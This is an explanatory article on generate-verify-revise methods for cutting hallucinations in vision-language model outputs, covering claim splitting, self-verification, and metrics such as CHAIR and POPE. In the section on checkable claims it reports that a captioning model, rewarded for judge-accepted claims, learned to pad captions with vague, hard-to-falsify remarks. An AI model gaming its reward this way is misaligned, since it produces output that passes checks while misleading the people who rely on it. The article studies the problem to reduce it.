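# Generate, Verify, Revise: Reducing Factual Errors in Vision-Language Model Outputs, and When Self-Verification Fails

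## What the procedure is and which errors it is meant to catch

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and produces text. Such models caption photographs, read documents and answer questions about medical scans, but their output sometimes contains statements that the image does not support, which researchers call hallucinations. One family of remedies tries to correct these errors after the model has drafted an answer. One step splits the draft into small claims, a verifier checks each claim against the image, and a last step rewrites the claims that fail.

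Suppose an image shows two white delivery trucks at a loading dock, a sign reading GATE 4, and a woman in a green jacket holding a tablet. A model writes: "Three white delivery trucks are parked at a loading dock beside a sign reading GATE 4. A woman in a green jacket is holding a clipboard." The prose is fine, but the model has miscounted the trucks and called the tablet a clipboard.

Splitting this draft gives claims that are each true or false on their own: there are three trucks, the trucks are white, the sign reads GATE 4, the jacket is green, the woman is holding a clipboard. The verifier, which may be the same model, another model or a tool, checks each claim against the image. If it works well, it accepts the colours and the sign and rejects the count and the clipboard. Revision then changes "three" to "two" and "clipboard" to "tablet" and leaves the rest unchanged. One pass of checking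 and revision is a round, and some systems run several. *Kestrel* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) allows up to three and stops early once the answer is stable. Chain-of-Verification, a well-known text-only method, uses a similar cycle. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues introduced it in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023).

### How fluent text leaves the image behind

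A typical vision-language model has a vision encoder, which turns the image into numerical features, a language model, and a connecting network that aligns the two. The language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *First Logit Boosting* (2026) describes how the model computes a probability for every candidate token from the image features, the user's prompt and all the tokens written so far, then picks from that distribution. Nothing in the formula guarantees that the image outweighs the other two inputs. *Watch Closely* (2025) identifies two sources of error: the encoder can distort local detail, and the preceding words can bias the model towards whatever usually follows them in text.

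Vision-language models can answer from language patterns rather than from the image. In *NoLan*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave the open model LLaVA-1.5 a picture of Snow White with six dwarfs. It produced "seven", both with the picture and without it. They also compared the model's token probabilities with and without the image on yes/no questions about objects. The image shifted the probabilities much less when the model answered wrongly (a divergence of 0.46 on a standard measure of distance between distributions) than when it answered correctly (1.20).

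Ren and colleagues conclude that the language side is mostly responsible for the errors, and add that the vision encoder alone judged 83% of the failed questions correctly. That figure is weaker support than it looks, because the precision and recall reported with it imply that the object was present in about 82% of those questions. Always answering yes would have scored almost as well.

Models also tend to invent objects that usually appear with the ones in an image. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, studied images containing a dining table. In four early models, between 56% and 66% of the invented objects were among the ten that most often accompany a dining table in the image collection. Similarly, a model may add a clipboard when it describes a person standing at a loading dock.

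A model's earlier words also influence its later ones. In *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked models questions about images, once on their own and once after a planted false description in the same conversation. The false description reduced the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 from 71% to 15%, but that of GPT-4V, the strongest model in the test, only from 60% to 52%. These are old models and the false descriptions were deliberate, but the same mechanism applies to any long draft. Once a draft mentions a third truck that isn't in the image, the model can easily go on to describe its driver.

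Raw attention to the image, meaning the weight a model places on image features as it writes a word, is a doubtful substitute for checking the claim itself. The evidence conflicts on whether invented objects receive less of it. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) reports that about 28% of the object words to which LLaVA-1.5 paid least attention were invented, compared with 9–12% of those that received more. *HaloProbe* (2026) finds that such a gap largely disappears after controlling for whether the caption has already mentioned the object. Invented objects also tend to come later in a caption, and at the same position they often receive as much attention as real ones, or more.

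Newer models still have this problem. The Decoder describes a test in which leading models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, were asked 200 visual questions with no image attached. They confidently described visual details in more than 60% of cases.

### Types of error

*ZINA* (Wada, Matsuda and colleagues) sorts caption errors into six types. The table applies these types to the loading dock and gives each type's share of all errors in two models' captions.

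| Type | Example of an error | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | a clipboard instead of a tablet | 30% | 40% |
| Attribute | a red jacket instead of a green one | 35% | 37% |
| Number | three trucks instead of two | 10% | 6% |
| Text in the image | GATE 7 instead of GATE 4 | 12% | 9% |
| Relation or position | the woman to the left of the trucks instead of the right | 8% | 7% |
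| Fact | the wrong name for the woman or the town | 5% | 1% |

Facts need separate treatment because many of them can't be checked against the image. If the draft adds that the woman manages the depot, or that the manufacturer stopped making these trucks in 2019, the verifier needs a document or a search, or else a way to abstain. Mao and colleagues let their verifier answer "insufficient" as well as "supported" or "contradicted". Outside facts also go out of date, which Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) describe as a problem for tests with fixed answer keys in *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*.

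Objects and attributes dominate the table, presumably in part because captions mention them so often. Direct questions give a better idea of what is hard for models. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B, a recent open model, hallucinated on 14% of questions about existence, 29% of those about attributes and 30% of those about relations. *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026) poses questions across several images at once, and GPT-5 correctly answered 78% of those about existence, 67% of those about position, 58% of those about attributes and 49% of those about counts.

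The leading models of late 2026 count much better than that, at least in single images. The *Object Counting Benchmark*, run by the computer-vision tools company Roboflow, includes tasks such as counting the workers standing on a steel grid or the capsules left in a blister pack. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 92.8% at high reasoning effort and Gemini 4 Neon scored 92.3% at low effort. Scores move in steps of about 1.35 points, which suggests the benchmark has about 74 questions, so a half-point difference between two models is not meaningful.

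Models are more uneven at reading text. Gemini 4 Carbon has the best overall score on that task in Roboflow's *Vision Evals*, at 87.2%. In Roboflow's *Claude Fable 5.1 vs GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra scores 95.9% on transcribing text but 60.9% on picking out a single value. The scoring explains some of that gap, since a transcription earns partial credit for similarity and a single value has to match exactly, but a gate number also has to be read exactly.

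Error rates of this size still matter in long descriptions. If descriptions make twenty claims each, and every claim has an independent 93% chance of being right, about three in four descriptions will contain at least one error.

### The measures

CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance, counts invented objects in captions. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues defined it in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018), and *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) still uses the same two formulas:

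- CHAIR per caption is the number of captions with at least one invented object, divided by the number of captions.
- CHAIR per object mention is the number of invented objects, divided by the number of objects mentioned.

If ten captions mention 50 objects in total, and four of the captions contain six invented objects between them, CHAIR is 40% per caption (4 of 10) and 12% per object mention (6 of 50). In an example from Rohrbach and colleagues, a caption describes a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, but the image shows no bench. One of the three objects mentioned is invented, so the caption scores 0.33 per object mention and 1.00 per caption.

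The original version of CHAIR covers only 80 kinds of object, the categories of the COCO image collection. These include trucks and people but not clipboards, and CHAIR ignores counts, so the faulty loading-dock draft would get a perfect score of zero. The score also depends on how much a model writes. When Li and colleagues asked LLaVA for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption", average length rose from 64 to 91 and the per-caption CHAIR score rose from 32.7% to 62.7%.

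That instability led them to propose POPE, the Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation, which replaces captions with yes/no questions such as "Is there a car in the image?" Half the questions concern objects that are present and half concern objects that are absent. The absent objects are chosen in one of three ways: at random, from objects common in the whole collection ("popular"), or from objects that often accompany the ones in the picture ("adversarial"). If a model says yes to all three questions about present objects and to one of three about absent objects, it gets five out of six right, an accuracy of 83%.

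A model that always answers yes scores 50%, and some early models came close to that. In 2023, mPLUG-Owl answered yes to 96% of the questions when the absent objects were chosen at random, and scored 53%. The choice of absent objects still affects newer models' scores. On one of the image collections that Mao and colleagues used, Qwen3-VL 8B scored 90.7% with random objects and 81.5% with adversarial ones. POPE covers only existence, which was the easiest question type in the two sets of direct questions above.

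CHAIR and POPE evaluate the model that writes or answers. A verifier needs different metrics because it can make two kinds of error. False acceptance is the share of wrong claims or answers that it accepts, and false rejection is the share of correct ones that it rejects. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct ones it accepts and the share of wrong ones it rejects, and chance level is 50%.

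Take 100 claims, of which 60 are right and 40 wrong. A verifier passes 28 of the wrong ones and rejects 6 of the right ones:

- False acceptance is 28/40, or 70%, and false rejection is 6/60, or 10%.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of 90% and 30%, which is 60%.

Plain accuracy would not reveal the weakness. A verifier that passed all 100 claims without checking them would be right 60% of the time, or 90% if only ten of the claims were wrong. Its balanced accuracy would be 50% in both cases.

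### Whether checking is easier than answering

The procedure relies on the assumption that an answer is easier to check than to produce. This is often true in algebra. Finding a number *x* for which *x*³ + *x* = 30 takes some work, but checking that *x* = 3 fits takes one line, 27 + 3 = 30, and does not require repeating the search.

Jin, Zhao and colleagues argue in *Verification Mirage* (2026) that visual questions do not automatically share this advantage. A verifier can't check "there are three trucks" by substituting it into an equation. It has to find and count the trucks, so checking can become answering the same question again. The draft already got this task wrong, and the verifier now has a plausible wrong answer in front of it.

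How much this matters probably depends on where the error came from. If the clipboard came from language habits or from an earlier sentence about paperwork, asking a short question in a fresh conversation, "What is the woman holding?", removes part of the cause. The snowballing experiment supports this, since LLaVA-1.5 answered 71% of the questions correctly without the false description. But if the encoder lost the detail that distinguishes a tablet from a clipboard, a second question sends the same poor features through the same model, and there is little reason to expect a better answer.

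This is why it matters what does the checking. In self-verification, the model that wrote the answer also checks it. This takes little computation and no other software, but Jin and colleagues found that models often accept their own errors. External verification uses another model or a tool. In Kestrel, a separate segmentation program outlines each truck, and the number of outlines is used as evidence of how many trucks there are. The tool can also be wrong, but it won't necessarily make the same mistakes as the model.

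Another choice is between prompting and training. Prompting leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so it works with any model that accepts an image and an instruction, including commercial models whose internals are inaccessible, but it uses extra computation on every answer. Training changes the parameters in advance and needs examples of errors and their corrections. For ZINA, 211 people marked the errors in about 6,900 model outputs, and Wada and colleagues added 20,000 synthetic examples. Their trained detector also takes a human-written caption of the image as input, which someone with a new photograph of a loading dock would not have.

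## Splitting a draft into claims that can be checked

A verifier could reject the loading-dock draft as a whole and be right, but nobody could tell from that verdict which words to change. Most of the draft is correct. Splitting it gives each statement its own verdict. The draft yields seven claims, two of them false:

| Claim | The same claim as a triple | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| There are trucks at a loading dock. | (trucks, at, loading dock) | yes |
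| There are three trucks. | (trucks, count, 3) | **no**, there are two |
| The trucks are white. | (trucks, is, white) | yes |
| A sign reads GATE 4. | (sign, reads, GATE 4) | yes |
| There is a woman. | (woman, exists in, image) | yes |
| The woman is wearing a green jacket. | (woman, wearing, green jacket) | yes |
| The woman is holding a clipboard. | (woman, holding, clipboard) | **no**, it is a tablet |

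None of the seven claims covers the draft's statement that the sign is beside the dock. If the sign were on the far side of the yard, the verifier would have no claim to reject.

Vethiappan, Soydaner and Wijnholds (2026), in *Atomic Visual Entailment*, measured how often models add or drop claims when splitting text. They had three text-only models split 100 one-sentence descriptions of images, and one of the researchers checked the results by hand. The best model, Qwen2.5-32B, added nothing in 98 cases and covered everything in 96. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 95 and 88, so it dropped claims more often than it invented them. Nearly two thirds of the descriptions in their test set contained only one claim, and long captions give a model many more chances to drop something.

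### Formats for claims

The simplest format is a short sentence. Jain, Barkur and colleagues (2026) print several decomposition prompts in the appendix of *A Glance Is All You Need*, a paper on training models to write detailed captions. The most specific one comes down to these rules:

- Give each claim one subject and one predicate, in at most 12 words.
- Keep closely linked facts together, so that "red car on the left" remains one claim.
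- Add nothing that the caption lacks, and leave out vague or subjective remarks.
- Include positions, colours, counts, the states of objects and any visible text.
- Aim for 5 to 15 claims, depending on the length of the caption.

The same appendix contains a much looser prompt from CapMAS, a system that splits, checks and rewrites captions. This prompt requires every part of the caption to become a claim and gives one example, in which "He is tall, thin, and pale" becomes three claims. A splitter could keep "three white trucks" whole under the earlier prompt, but is more likely to separate the number from the colour under the CapMAS prompt. Separating them is better here because the number is wrong and the colour is right.

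A limit of 15 claims is also too low for a long caption. Jain and colleagues found that the final CapMAS captions averaged 186 words and 29 claims, of which 7 were false. But splitting a draft into more claims makes it more likely that the verifier will wrongly reject a true one. Suppose a verifier has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting each true claim, independently of the others. The loading-dock draft has five true claims, so the chance that the verifier rejects at least one of them is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. For a caption with 22 true claims, the chance is 90%.

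Triples are more rigid. *Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses them in a system called TIGER. Each triple has a subject, a relation and an object, and the subject must be a bare noun, so "A red car is parked near a tall building" becomes (car, is, red), (car, parked near, building) and (building, is, tall). Where possible, the relations come from a standard list, with "is" for attributes, "count" for numbers and fixed terms such as "left of" for positions. A program can then compare two triples field by field. If the draft yields (trucks, count, 3) and a separate reading of the image yields (trucks, count, 2), the last fields differ, and TIGER uses this conflict to choose what to repair.

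Short answers need a different approach because they may not be claims on their own. "Three" is true or false only as an answer to a question, such as "How many trucks are at the dock?" Kestrel, the system with the segmentation program, derives its claims from the question and sorts them by type. Sorting helps because different types of claims need different checks. In *OmniHallu* (2026), GPT-4.1 splits captions into claims, an object detector checks the ones about objects, and three vision-language models independently judge the ones about attributes, relations and events.

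For captions, short sentences are the safest default because they can express almost anything and every verifier can read them. Triples make sense when a program compares the claims. For a short answer, one claim that combines the question and the answer is often enough.

Multi-step reasoning fits none of these formats well. Suppose a model reads "20 pallets" on the side of each truck, counts three trucks and concludes that they can carry 60 pallets. The conclusion is wrong even though the multiplication is correct. The total doesn't appear in the image, so checking that claim alone achieves little. It works better to keep the steps in order, record which earlier claims each step relies on, and check the observations against the image and the arithmetic against the observations. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that triples are a poor fit for abstract or causal content, which includes much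 of this kind of reasoning.

### Listing facts instead of describing the scene

Asking for separate facts may reduce errors even before any checking takes place. Zhao and colleagues tested this with nine pairs of things that often appear together in COCO captions. For each pair they collected about 110 photographs that contained the first thing, the cue, but not the second:

| Cue in the image | Absent object |
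|---|---|
| kitchen | knife |
| dining table | cup |
| bed | person |
| beach | umbrella |
| water | boat |
| snow | skis |
| grass | dog |
| sky | airplane |
| road | car |

The test used 1,000 images. The open model Qwen2.5-Omni-7B either described each image freely or listed facts about it one by one, with the same decoding settings. Zhao and colleagues then counted how many outputs mentioned the absent object. They plotted results for four of the nine pairs, and in all four, free descriptions mentioned the object more often. Listing facts reduced the mentions by a factor of about 2.6. In one example, a person is wakeboarding and no boat is visible. When describing the image freely, the model wrote that the tow rope was attached to a boat. When listing facts, it wrote that the rope was connected to an unseen source.

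Their explanation resembles the snowballing effect. If a draft mentions water and a rope early on, the model is more likely to mention a boat later. A list of short facts gives the model less of a story to continue.

The better score could also come from lists that name fewer things, because the measure counts outputs and the comparison does not control for how many things each list names. The comparison also covers only one 7-billion-parameter model, and the leading models of late 2026 may have less to gain.

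Splitting a finished draft does not bring this benefit, because if the draft mentions three trucks, the claims will too. The model has to list facts directly from the image, either as its first draft or in a second reading without access to the draft. TIGER takes the second approach, extracting facts from the image and the draft separately.

### What makes a claim checkable

Some claims can't be checked by looking at the image, however well they are phrased. In *BalCapRL*, a method for training captioning models, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) ask first whether a person could physically point to the thing in the image, and then whether the claim is true. A red door or the words on a sign can pass both parts of this test. "Happy" and "family" fail the first part. A purple elephant that isn't in the image passes the first part, because a person could point to it if it were there, but fails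 the second.

Ye and colleagues use that strict version only for training. When they score finished captions, they also accept claims that a person could support by pointing to visible evidence. For example, "The man is likely a chef" passes if he wears a chef's hat and an apron in a kitchen, but "They are a family" still fails unless the evidence is unusually strong.

At the loading dock, the wider test would allow "The woman is recording a delivery" if she stood beside an open truck, looking from the boxes to her tablet. If the tablet were the only evidence, the claim would be a guess and the test would exclude it. Careful people could disagree about cases in between, so it helps to have the verifier cite the evidence it relies on.

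Claims about mood mostly fail because an image can show a smile but not pride or a "welcoming atmosphere". The wider test allows ordinary knowledge to connect something visible to a conclusion, as with the chef's hat, but not to replace the visible evidence. The claim that the manufacturer stopped making these trucks in 2019 therefore fails even if it is true.

Ye and colleagues treat a claim that fails either part of the test as unverified. That suits training, where the aim is to discourage such claims, although they acknowledge that it may undervalue reasonable inferences. A correction procedure needs to distinguish false claims from claims it cannot check, or the reviser will delete true background information along with the errors.

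Dropping the test altogether can make captions less useful. Ye and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL with and without it, rewarding the model partly for the share of its claims that a judge accepted. Without the test, the model learned to fill its captions with remarks that are hard to judge false. It described a picture of three stone blocks as "a serene and contemplative scene" whose arrangement was "deliberate and thoughtful". On a benchmark that measures how well captions support question answering, this model scored 63.5, compared with 75.0 for the one trained with the test and 70.0 for the original model.

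Hedges cause a similar problem. A CapMAS caption quoted by Jain and colleagues calls a mountain view "likely a popular hiking or nature-watching spot", and the word "likely" makes the claim almost impossible to refute. *IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) instructs its splitter to restate hedges as direct assertions and leave out interpretive claims. The restated claim is easier to judge but stronger than what the model wrote, so a rejection may only mean that the hedge was appropriate.

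Leaving interpretive claims off the list doesn't remove them from the draft, either. Unless the procedure tracks them separately, they reach the reader unchecked.

### Where splitting goes wrong

If the draft's second sentence had been "She is holding a clipboard", a verifier that saw only this claim could not identify who "she" was. Vethiappan and colleagues therefore tell their splitter to replace unclear pronouns with nouns. A claim can also include too much detail. "The woman in the green jacket is holding a tablet" contains a second claim, about the jacket, and a verifier might reject the whole sentence because the jacket is blue. If there is only one woman in the image, "the woman" is enough.

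A draft can be false even when each of its claims is true on its own. Suppose an image shows two women, one wearing a green jacket and the other holding a tablet. If the draft says the same woman is doing both, the claims "a woman is wearing a green jacket" and "a woman is holding a tablet" still pass. TIGER deals with this by linking triples that share an entity.

Zhao and colleagues had Gemini 3.5 Flash split a sample of outputs into claims and label them, and people audited a fifth of the results. Triples could express 87% of the 637 claims in COCO captions, but more than half of those needed several linked triples. Triples could also express 78% of the claims in answers to questions about images and 74% of those in descriptions of audio clips. Abstract, subjective or causal claims made up 9–14% of the total, and most of the other claims that triples couldn't express involved time or relations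 among more than two things.

Compound claims are hard to correct when the verifier rejects them as a whole. A rejection of "three white trucks are parked at the dock" doesn't indicate whether the reviser should change the number, the colour or the place.

A false presupposition does more damage because it can affect many claims at once. Suppose the draft went on to describe the third truck's open rear door and its driver in a red cap. Splitting produces separate claims about the door, the driver and the cap, all of which assume a truck that isn't there. The verifier might accept the claim about the door because the second truck has an open one. Wada and colleagues point out that errors in captions often depend on one another in this way, with an invented object leading to invented attributes and relations. When they generate training examples with fewer errors, they remove an error together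 with everything that depends on it.

By the same logic, a checking procedure should check existence and number first, and hold back any claim about an object that fails. Claims should also be worded so that a wrong number does not make a correct colour claim false. The table at the start of this section therefore has "The trucks are white" rather than "The three trucks are white".

The splitter can also hide an error by correcting it. If it can see the image, it may write "There are two trucks", and the verifier will accept a claim that the draft never made. Vethiappan and colleagues don't show their splitter the image. Even without the image, a splitter can paraphrase a claim into a more plausible one. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026), which deals only with text, has the splitter copy claims word for word for this reason. Strict copying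 rules out replacing pronouns, but a splitter can replace them and copy every other word.

Even a well-made claim can be harder to judge alone than in context. Vethiappan and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B whether an image supported a description, contradicted it or left it open. In one variant, the models judged each fact separately, and a rule combined the verdicts, marking the description as contradicted if any fact was. Compared with judging the description as a whole, this corrected errors in 468 of the 17,901 test cases but introduced errors in 644. It did worse than whole-description judging when descriptions contained two or more facts.

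When the models saw all the facts together, the best accuracy was 75.7%, compared with 75.4% for whole descriptions. Splitting therefore barely improved accuracy, and it helps correction mainly by locating the error. The combining rule probably explains some of the losses when the facts were judged separately, since one mistaken verdict could overturn a correct answer. A correction procedure doesn't need such a rule because it can act on each verdict separately.

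Showing the verifier the whole draft restores the missing links between claims, but it also exposes the verifier again to the draft's mentions of the three trucks and the clipboard. A compromise is to supply only the context that identifies the subject, such as "the woman near the sign".

### What the draft left out

Checking claims cannot reveal something the draft never mentioned. If a forklift stood behind the trucks, a corrected draft could pass every check and still omit it.

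Jain and colleagues measured omissions by asking multiple-choice questions about an image and having a model answer them from the caption alone. They compared ordinary captioning with CapMAS and several training methods. The share of questions answered correctly hardly differed between methods, and the best reached only 60%. Differences in overall quality came almost entirely from how many of the stated claims were true. One test photograph shows cars on a railway wagon labelled "MILSPED AML". The CapMAS caption, which had been split, checked and rewritten, did not mention the label.

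Finding omissions requires listing facts from the image and checking which ones the draft lacks. TIGER produces such a list but uses it to score the claims already in the draft, and its rewriting prompt forbids new factual details.

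## Asking the same model to check each claim

Once the draft is a list of claims, the model that wrote it needs only another prompt to check them. How well this works depends a lot on the prompt's wording and on whether the model can see its draft while it answers.

### Chain-of-Verification

Most self-checking methods descend from Chain-of-Verification, which Dhuliawala and colleagues tested on Llama 65B, a text-only model. The same model carries out four steps:

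1. It writes a draft answer.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would test the facts in it.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It rewrites the draft in the light of the answers.

In their example, ChatGPT lists politicians born in New York and includes Hillary Clinton. When asked the check question "Where was Hillary Clinton born?", the model answers Chicago, then leaves her out of the final list.

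The variants differ mainly in how they carry out step 3. The joint variant writes and answers the questions in a single prompt that also contains the draft, so the model may repeat the draft's errors in its answers. The two-step variant answers the questions in a new prompt without the draft. The factored variant answers each question in a separate prompt, so the answers can't influence one another either. For biographies, Dhuliawala and colleagues also tried a factored variant with an extra prompt that compares each answer with the draft and labels the fact consistent, inconsistent or partially consistent.

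| Method | Lists from Wikidata | Lists from Wikipedia categories | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 17% | 12% | 55.9% |
| Joint | 29% | 15% | 60.8% |
| Two-step | 36% | 21% | not tested |
| Factored | 32% | 22% | 63.7% |
| Factored with comparison | not tested | not tested | 71.4% |

The figures are the share of listed names, or of facts in a biography, that were correct. Hiding the draft helped in all three tests, but the joint variant had already improved on the draft. In the biographies, the explicit comparison added 7.7 points, while hiding the draft added 2.9. The two list tests had only about 55 questions each, so they are weak evidence for ranking the two-step and factored variants.

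Some of the improvement came from deleting content. The two-step variant cut the average number of wrong names in a Wikidata list from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also cut the correct names from 0.59 to 0.38. Biographies did better, shrinking from 16.6 facts to 12.3 with the comparison step. That works out to roughly 9.3 correct facts before and 8.8 after, while wrong facts fell by about half.

The method works because the model can often correctly answer a separate question about a fact that it gets wrong in a long answer. Only about 17% of the names in the Wikidata lists were right, yet the model answered about 70% of the individual check questions correctly. The method exploits the difference between these tasks, since recalling where a given person was born is easier than producing a name that fits both a profession and a city.

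Open questions also did better than yes/no questions. On the Wikipedia lists, the factored variant reached 22% with open questions and 19% with yes/no questions. GPT-3.5 correctly gave 29 July 1957 when asked for the birth date of the Japanese politician Fumio Kishida, but answered yes when then asked whether he was born on 27 July. A yes/no question contains the suspect answer, so the model is still exposed to it when the draft is hidden.

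### Two truck claims in a factored check

A draft might claim that there are three trucks and that the trucks are white. The model needs the draft to write the check questions, so the questions can repeat its errors. If the count is wrong, "What colour are the three trucks?" would carry the wrong number into the next step. Each question should therefore include only the details needed to identify its subject. A program then opens a new conversation for each question, containing only that question and the image.

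| Step | Number | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | There are three trucks. | The trucks are white. |
| Question | How many trucks are at the loading dock? | What colour are the trucks? |
| Answer without the draft | Two | White |
| Comparison with the claim | inconsistent | consistent |
| Instruction for the rewrite | change "three" to "two" | keep "white" |

If the model miscounts because one truck's trailer looks like a separate vehicle, it may well answer "three" again when asked to check, and the false claim passes. Agreement shows only that the model gave the same answer twice. If the answers differ, the draft could still be right and the new answer wrong. Chain-of-Verification has no rule for such cases and leaves the rewrite to the model. A cautious system would ask again or use another verifier.

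The comparison also needs some tolerance. An answer of "off-white" should not count against a claim of "white", and "white with a blue stripe" adds a detail without contradicting the claim.

For the draft's seven claims, the procedure takes 17 model calls: one to write the draft, one to plan the questions, seven to answer them, seven to compare the answers and one to rewrite the draft. The seven calls that answer the questions don't depend on one another, so they can run at the same time.

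### Describing an image and answering questions about it

The most favourable result for self-checking on images comes from *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026). In one of its examples, LLaVA-1.5 describes a clock on the wall of a room that has none, but answers no when asked "Is there a clock in the image?"

To find out how often this happens, they had the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 caption 500 COCO images and used CHAIR to find the invented objects. They then asked the model whether each of those objects was in the image and deleted the ones for which it answered no. The share of captions with an invented object fell from 49.0% to 36.0%, and the share of object mentions that were invented fell from 14.3% to 9.3%.

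Asking one short question per object produced a real improvement, but the drop in the per-mention rate implies that the model rejected only about 39% of the objects it had hallucinated and confirmed the rest.

The test also could not measure false alarms, because Chen and colleagues asked only about objects that CHAIR had already marked as invented. The right answer was always "no", so a model that gave that answer to every question would have reduced both scores to zero. In practice, nobody knows in advance which objects are invented, so the verifier has to ask about the real ones too.

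Real objects made up about 86% of mentions. If the model had wrongly denied 6.4% of these, the captions would have lost as many real objects as invented ones. The CHAIR scores would have barely changed, with the per-mention score at 9.9% instead of 9.3% and the per-caption score the same.

A false-rejection rate of that size is quite plausible. *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (Han, Cho and Hong, 2026) reports POPE scores for the same model, and the accuracy and F1 together imply that the model rejected about 23% of the objects that were present. The rate is probably lower for objects the model itself mentioned, because POPE also includes questions about small objects that a caption would skip.

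Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to language priors, which influence the model less when it answers a short question about one object than when it writes a long description. The snowballing experiment with the same model is consistent with this explanation.

A similar gap exists for facts that a model recalls from training, and it has been found in much stronger models. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, asked GPT 5.4 for the final scores of basketball games played around 2013, and it gave the right score 50% of the time. When they supplied a score and asked whether it was right, GPT 5.4 accepted 80% of the correct scores and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones, a balanced accuracy of 84%. More reasoning effort did not close the gap, but it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept any statement, true or false.

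Their training experiments suggest a reason. Smaller open models learned to recognise a new fact before they could produce it, and recognising it only requires answering yes or no. This explanation only partly applies to images. A model may remember a score well enough to recognise it but not to recall it, whereas a vision-language model receives the same image when it drafts and when it checks. In addition, the researchers supplied the wrong scores, and a model may be worse at rejecting its own mistakes.

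One practical idea that does carry over is asking about both rival values. Davidson and colleagues calculate that GPT 5.4 would accept only the right score in 70% of disputes and only the wrong one in 2.4%. In the rest, it would accept both or neither. At the loading dock, if a verifier says yes to both "Are there two trucks?" and "Are there three trucks?", its yes is little evidence for either count.

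### Five ways to ask

A direct yes/no question and a self-written open question are the simplest options. Other methods reword the question several times, read the model's probabilities instead of its reply, or test whether the image made any difference. Applied to the claim about the number of trucks, they look like this:

| Method | What the model receives | When the claim passes |
|---|---|---|
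| Direct verdict | the image and "Are there three trucks?" | the model answers yes |
| Self-written question | the image and "How many trucks are there?" | the answer matches the draft |
| Pooled paraphrases | the image and several wordings of the yes/no question | yes wins across the wordings |
| True/False probability | the image and "True or False? There are three trucks." | "True" is sufficiently more probable than "False" |
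| Blanked image | the claim, once with the image and once with a blank | the image makes the claim sufficiently more probable |

**True/False probability.** The captioning system CapMAS scores each claim using the probabilities the model assigns to "True" and "False". Jain and colleagues give the score as *h* = −log(max(*p*(True) − *p*(False), ε)), where ε is a tiny positive number that keeps the logarithm defined. A claim passes if *h* is below a threshold. If the model gives "True" 0.9 and "False" 0.1, *h* is 0.22. If it gives them 0.6 and 0.4, *h* is 1.61. A threshold of 1 would pass the first claim and reject the second, even though the model favours "True" for both. The threshold lets a user decide how sure the model has to be, but the method needs access to token probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide.

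Jain and colleagues tested CapMAS as a whole, without testing this score separately. CapMAS raised the share of true claims from 78.8% in plain Qwen2.5-VL-7B captions to 84.7%, and took 115 seconds per image instead of 9. It also samples five captions and merges them before any checking, so the improvement can't be credited to the score.

**Pooled paraphrases.** *Taming Object Hallucinations with Verified Atomic Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called TACO. A text model turns the draft into yes/no questions and rewords each several times, and the vision-language model answers every version. TACO then scores the majority answer either by agreement, which is the share of answers that match it, or by confidence, which is the sum of the matching answers' probabilities divided by the number of wordings. If three of five wordings get a yes, with probabilities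 of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, agreement is 0.60 and confidence is 0.46.

Unlike Chen and colleagues, they checked whole descriptions, so the verifier could also reject real objects. On AMBER, a benchmark of image descriptions that records both invented objects and how many of the real ones a description covers, the version based on agreement gave these results:

| Model | Invented objects (CHAIR) | Real objects covered |
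|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 11.7% → 6.5% | 51.1% → 48.5% |
| CogVLM2 | 11.3% → 7.6% | 61.9% → 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.7% → 5.3% | 63.3% → 61.9% |

This is better evidence for self-checking than the test on known errors, because it shows how many real objects are lost, and the loss is small. The benefit shrinks as the models improve, from a 44% cut in invented objects for LLaVA-1.5 to 21% for Qwen2.5-VL. Claude models wrote the questions and the final text without seeing the images, so the small models were used only to examine the images.

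Paraphrasing contributes less than TACO's headline scores suggest. On POPE with randomly chosen absent objects, LLaVA-1.5 scored 83.5% when it answered once, 89.0% under TACO without paraphrasing and 89.3% with it. Each POPE question already concerns a single object, so TACO had nothing to split into separate claims. Most of the gain over answering once probably came from using the model's more probable answer instead of one sampled at random. Han and colleagues got 87.2% from the same model just by comparing the probabilities of yes and no. Paraphrasing helped more with the adversarial questions, where it raised accuracy from 81.7% to 84.9%.

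Pooling can also overcorrect. On HallusionBench, a set of deliberately difficult visual questions, CogVLM2 originally said yes too often by 17 percentage points, but with TACO it said yes too rarely by 7 or 8 points. The questions need positive wording, because both LLaVA-1.5 and CogVLM2 often gave inconsistent answers to questions such as "Are there no balls in the image?", even when they answered the positive version correctly.

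Liu and colleagues found that answers to paraphrases of a question disagreed significantly more when the models got the question wrong. A procedure could therefore reserve its more compute-intensive checks for claims where the answers disagree. Pooling the answers also takes a lot of computation, since checking seven claims in five wordings each takes 35 calls with the image.

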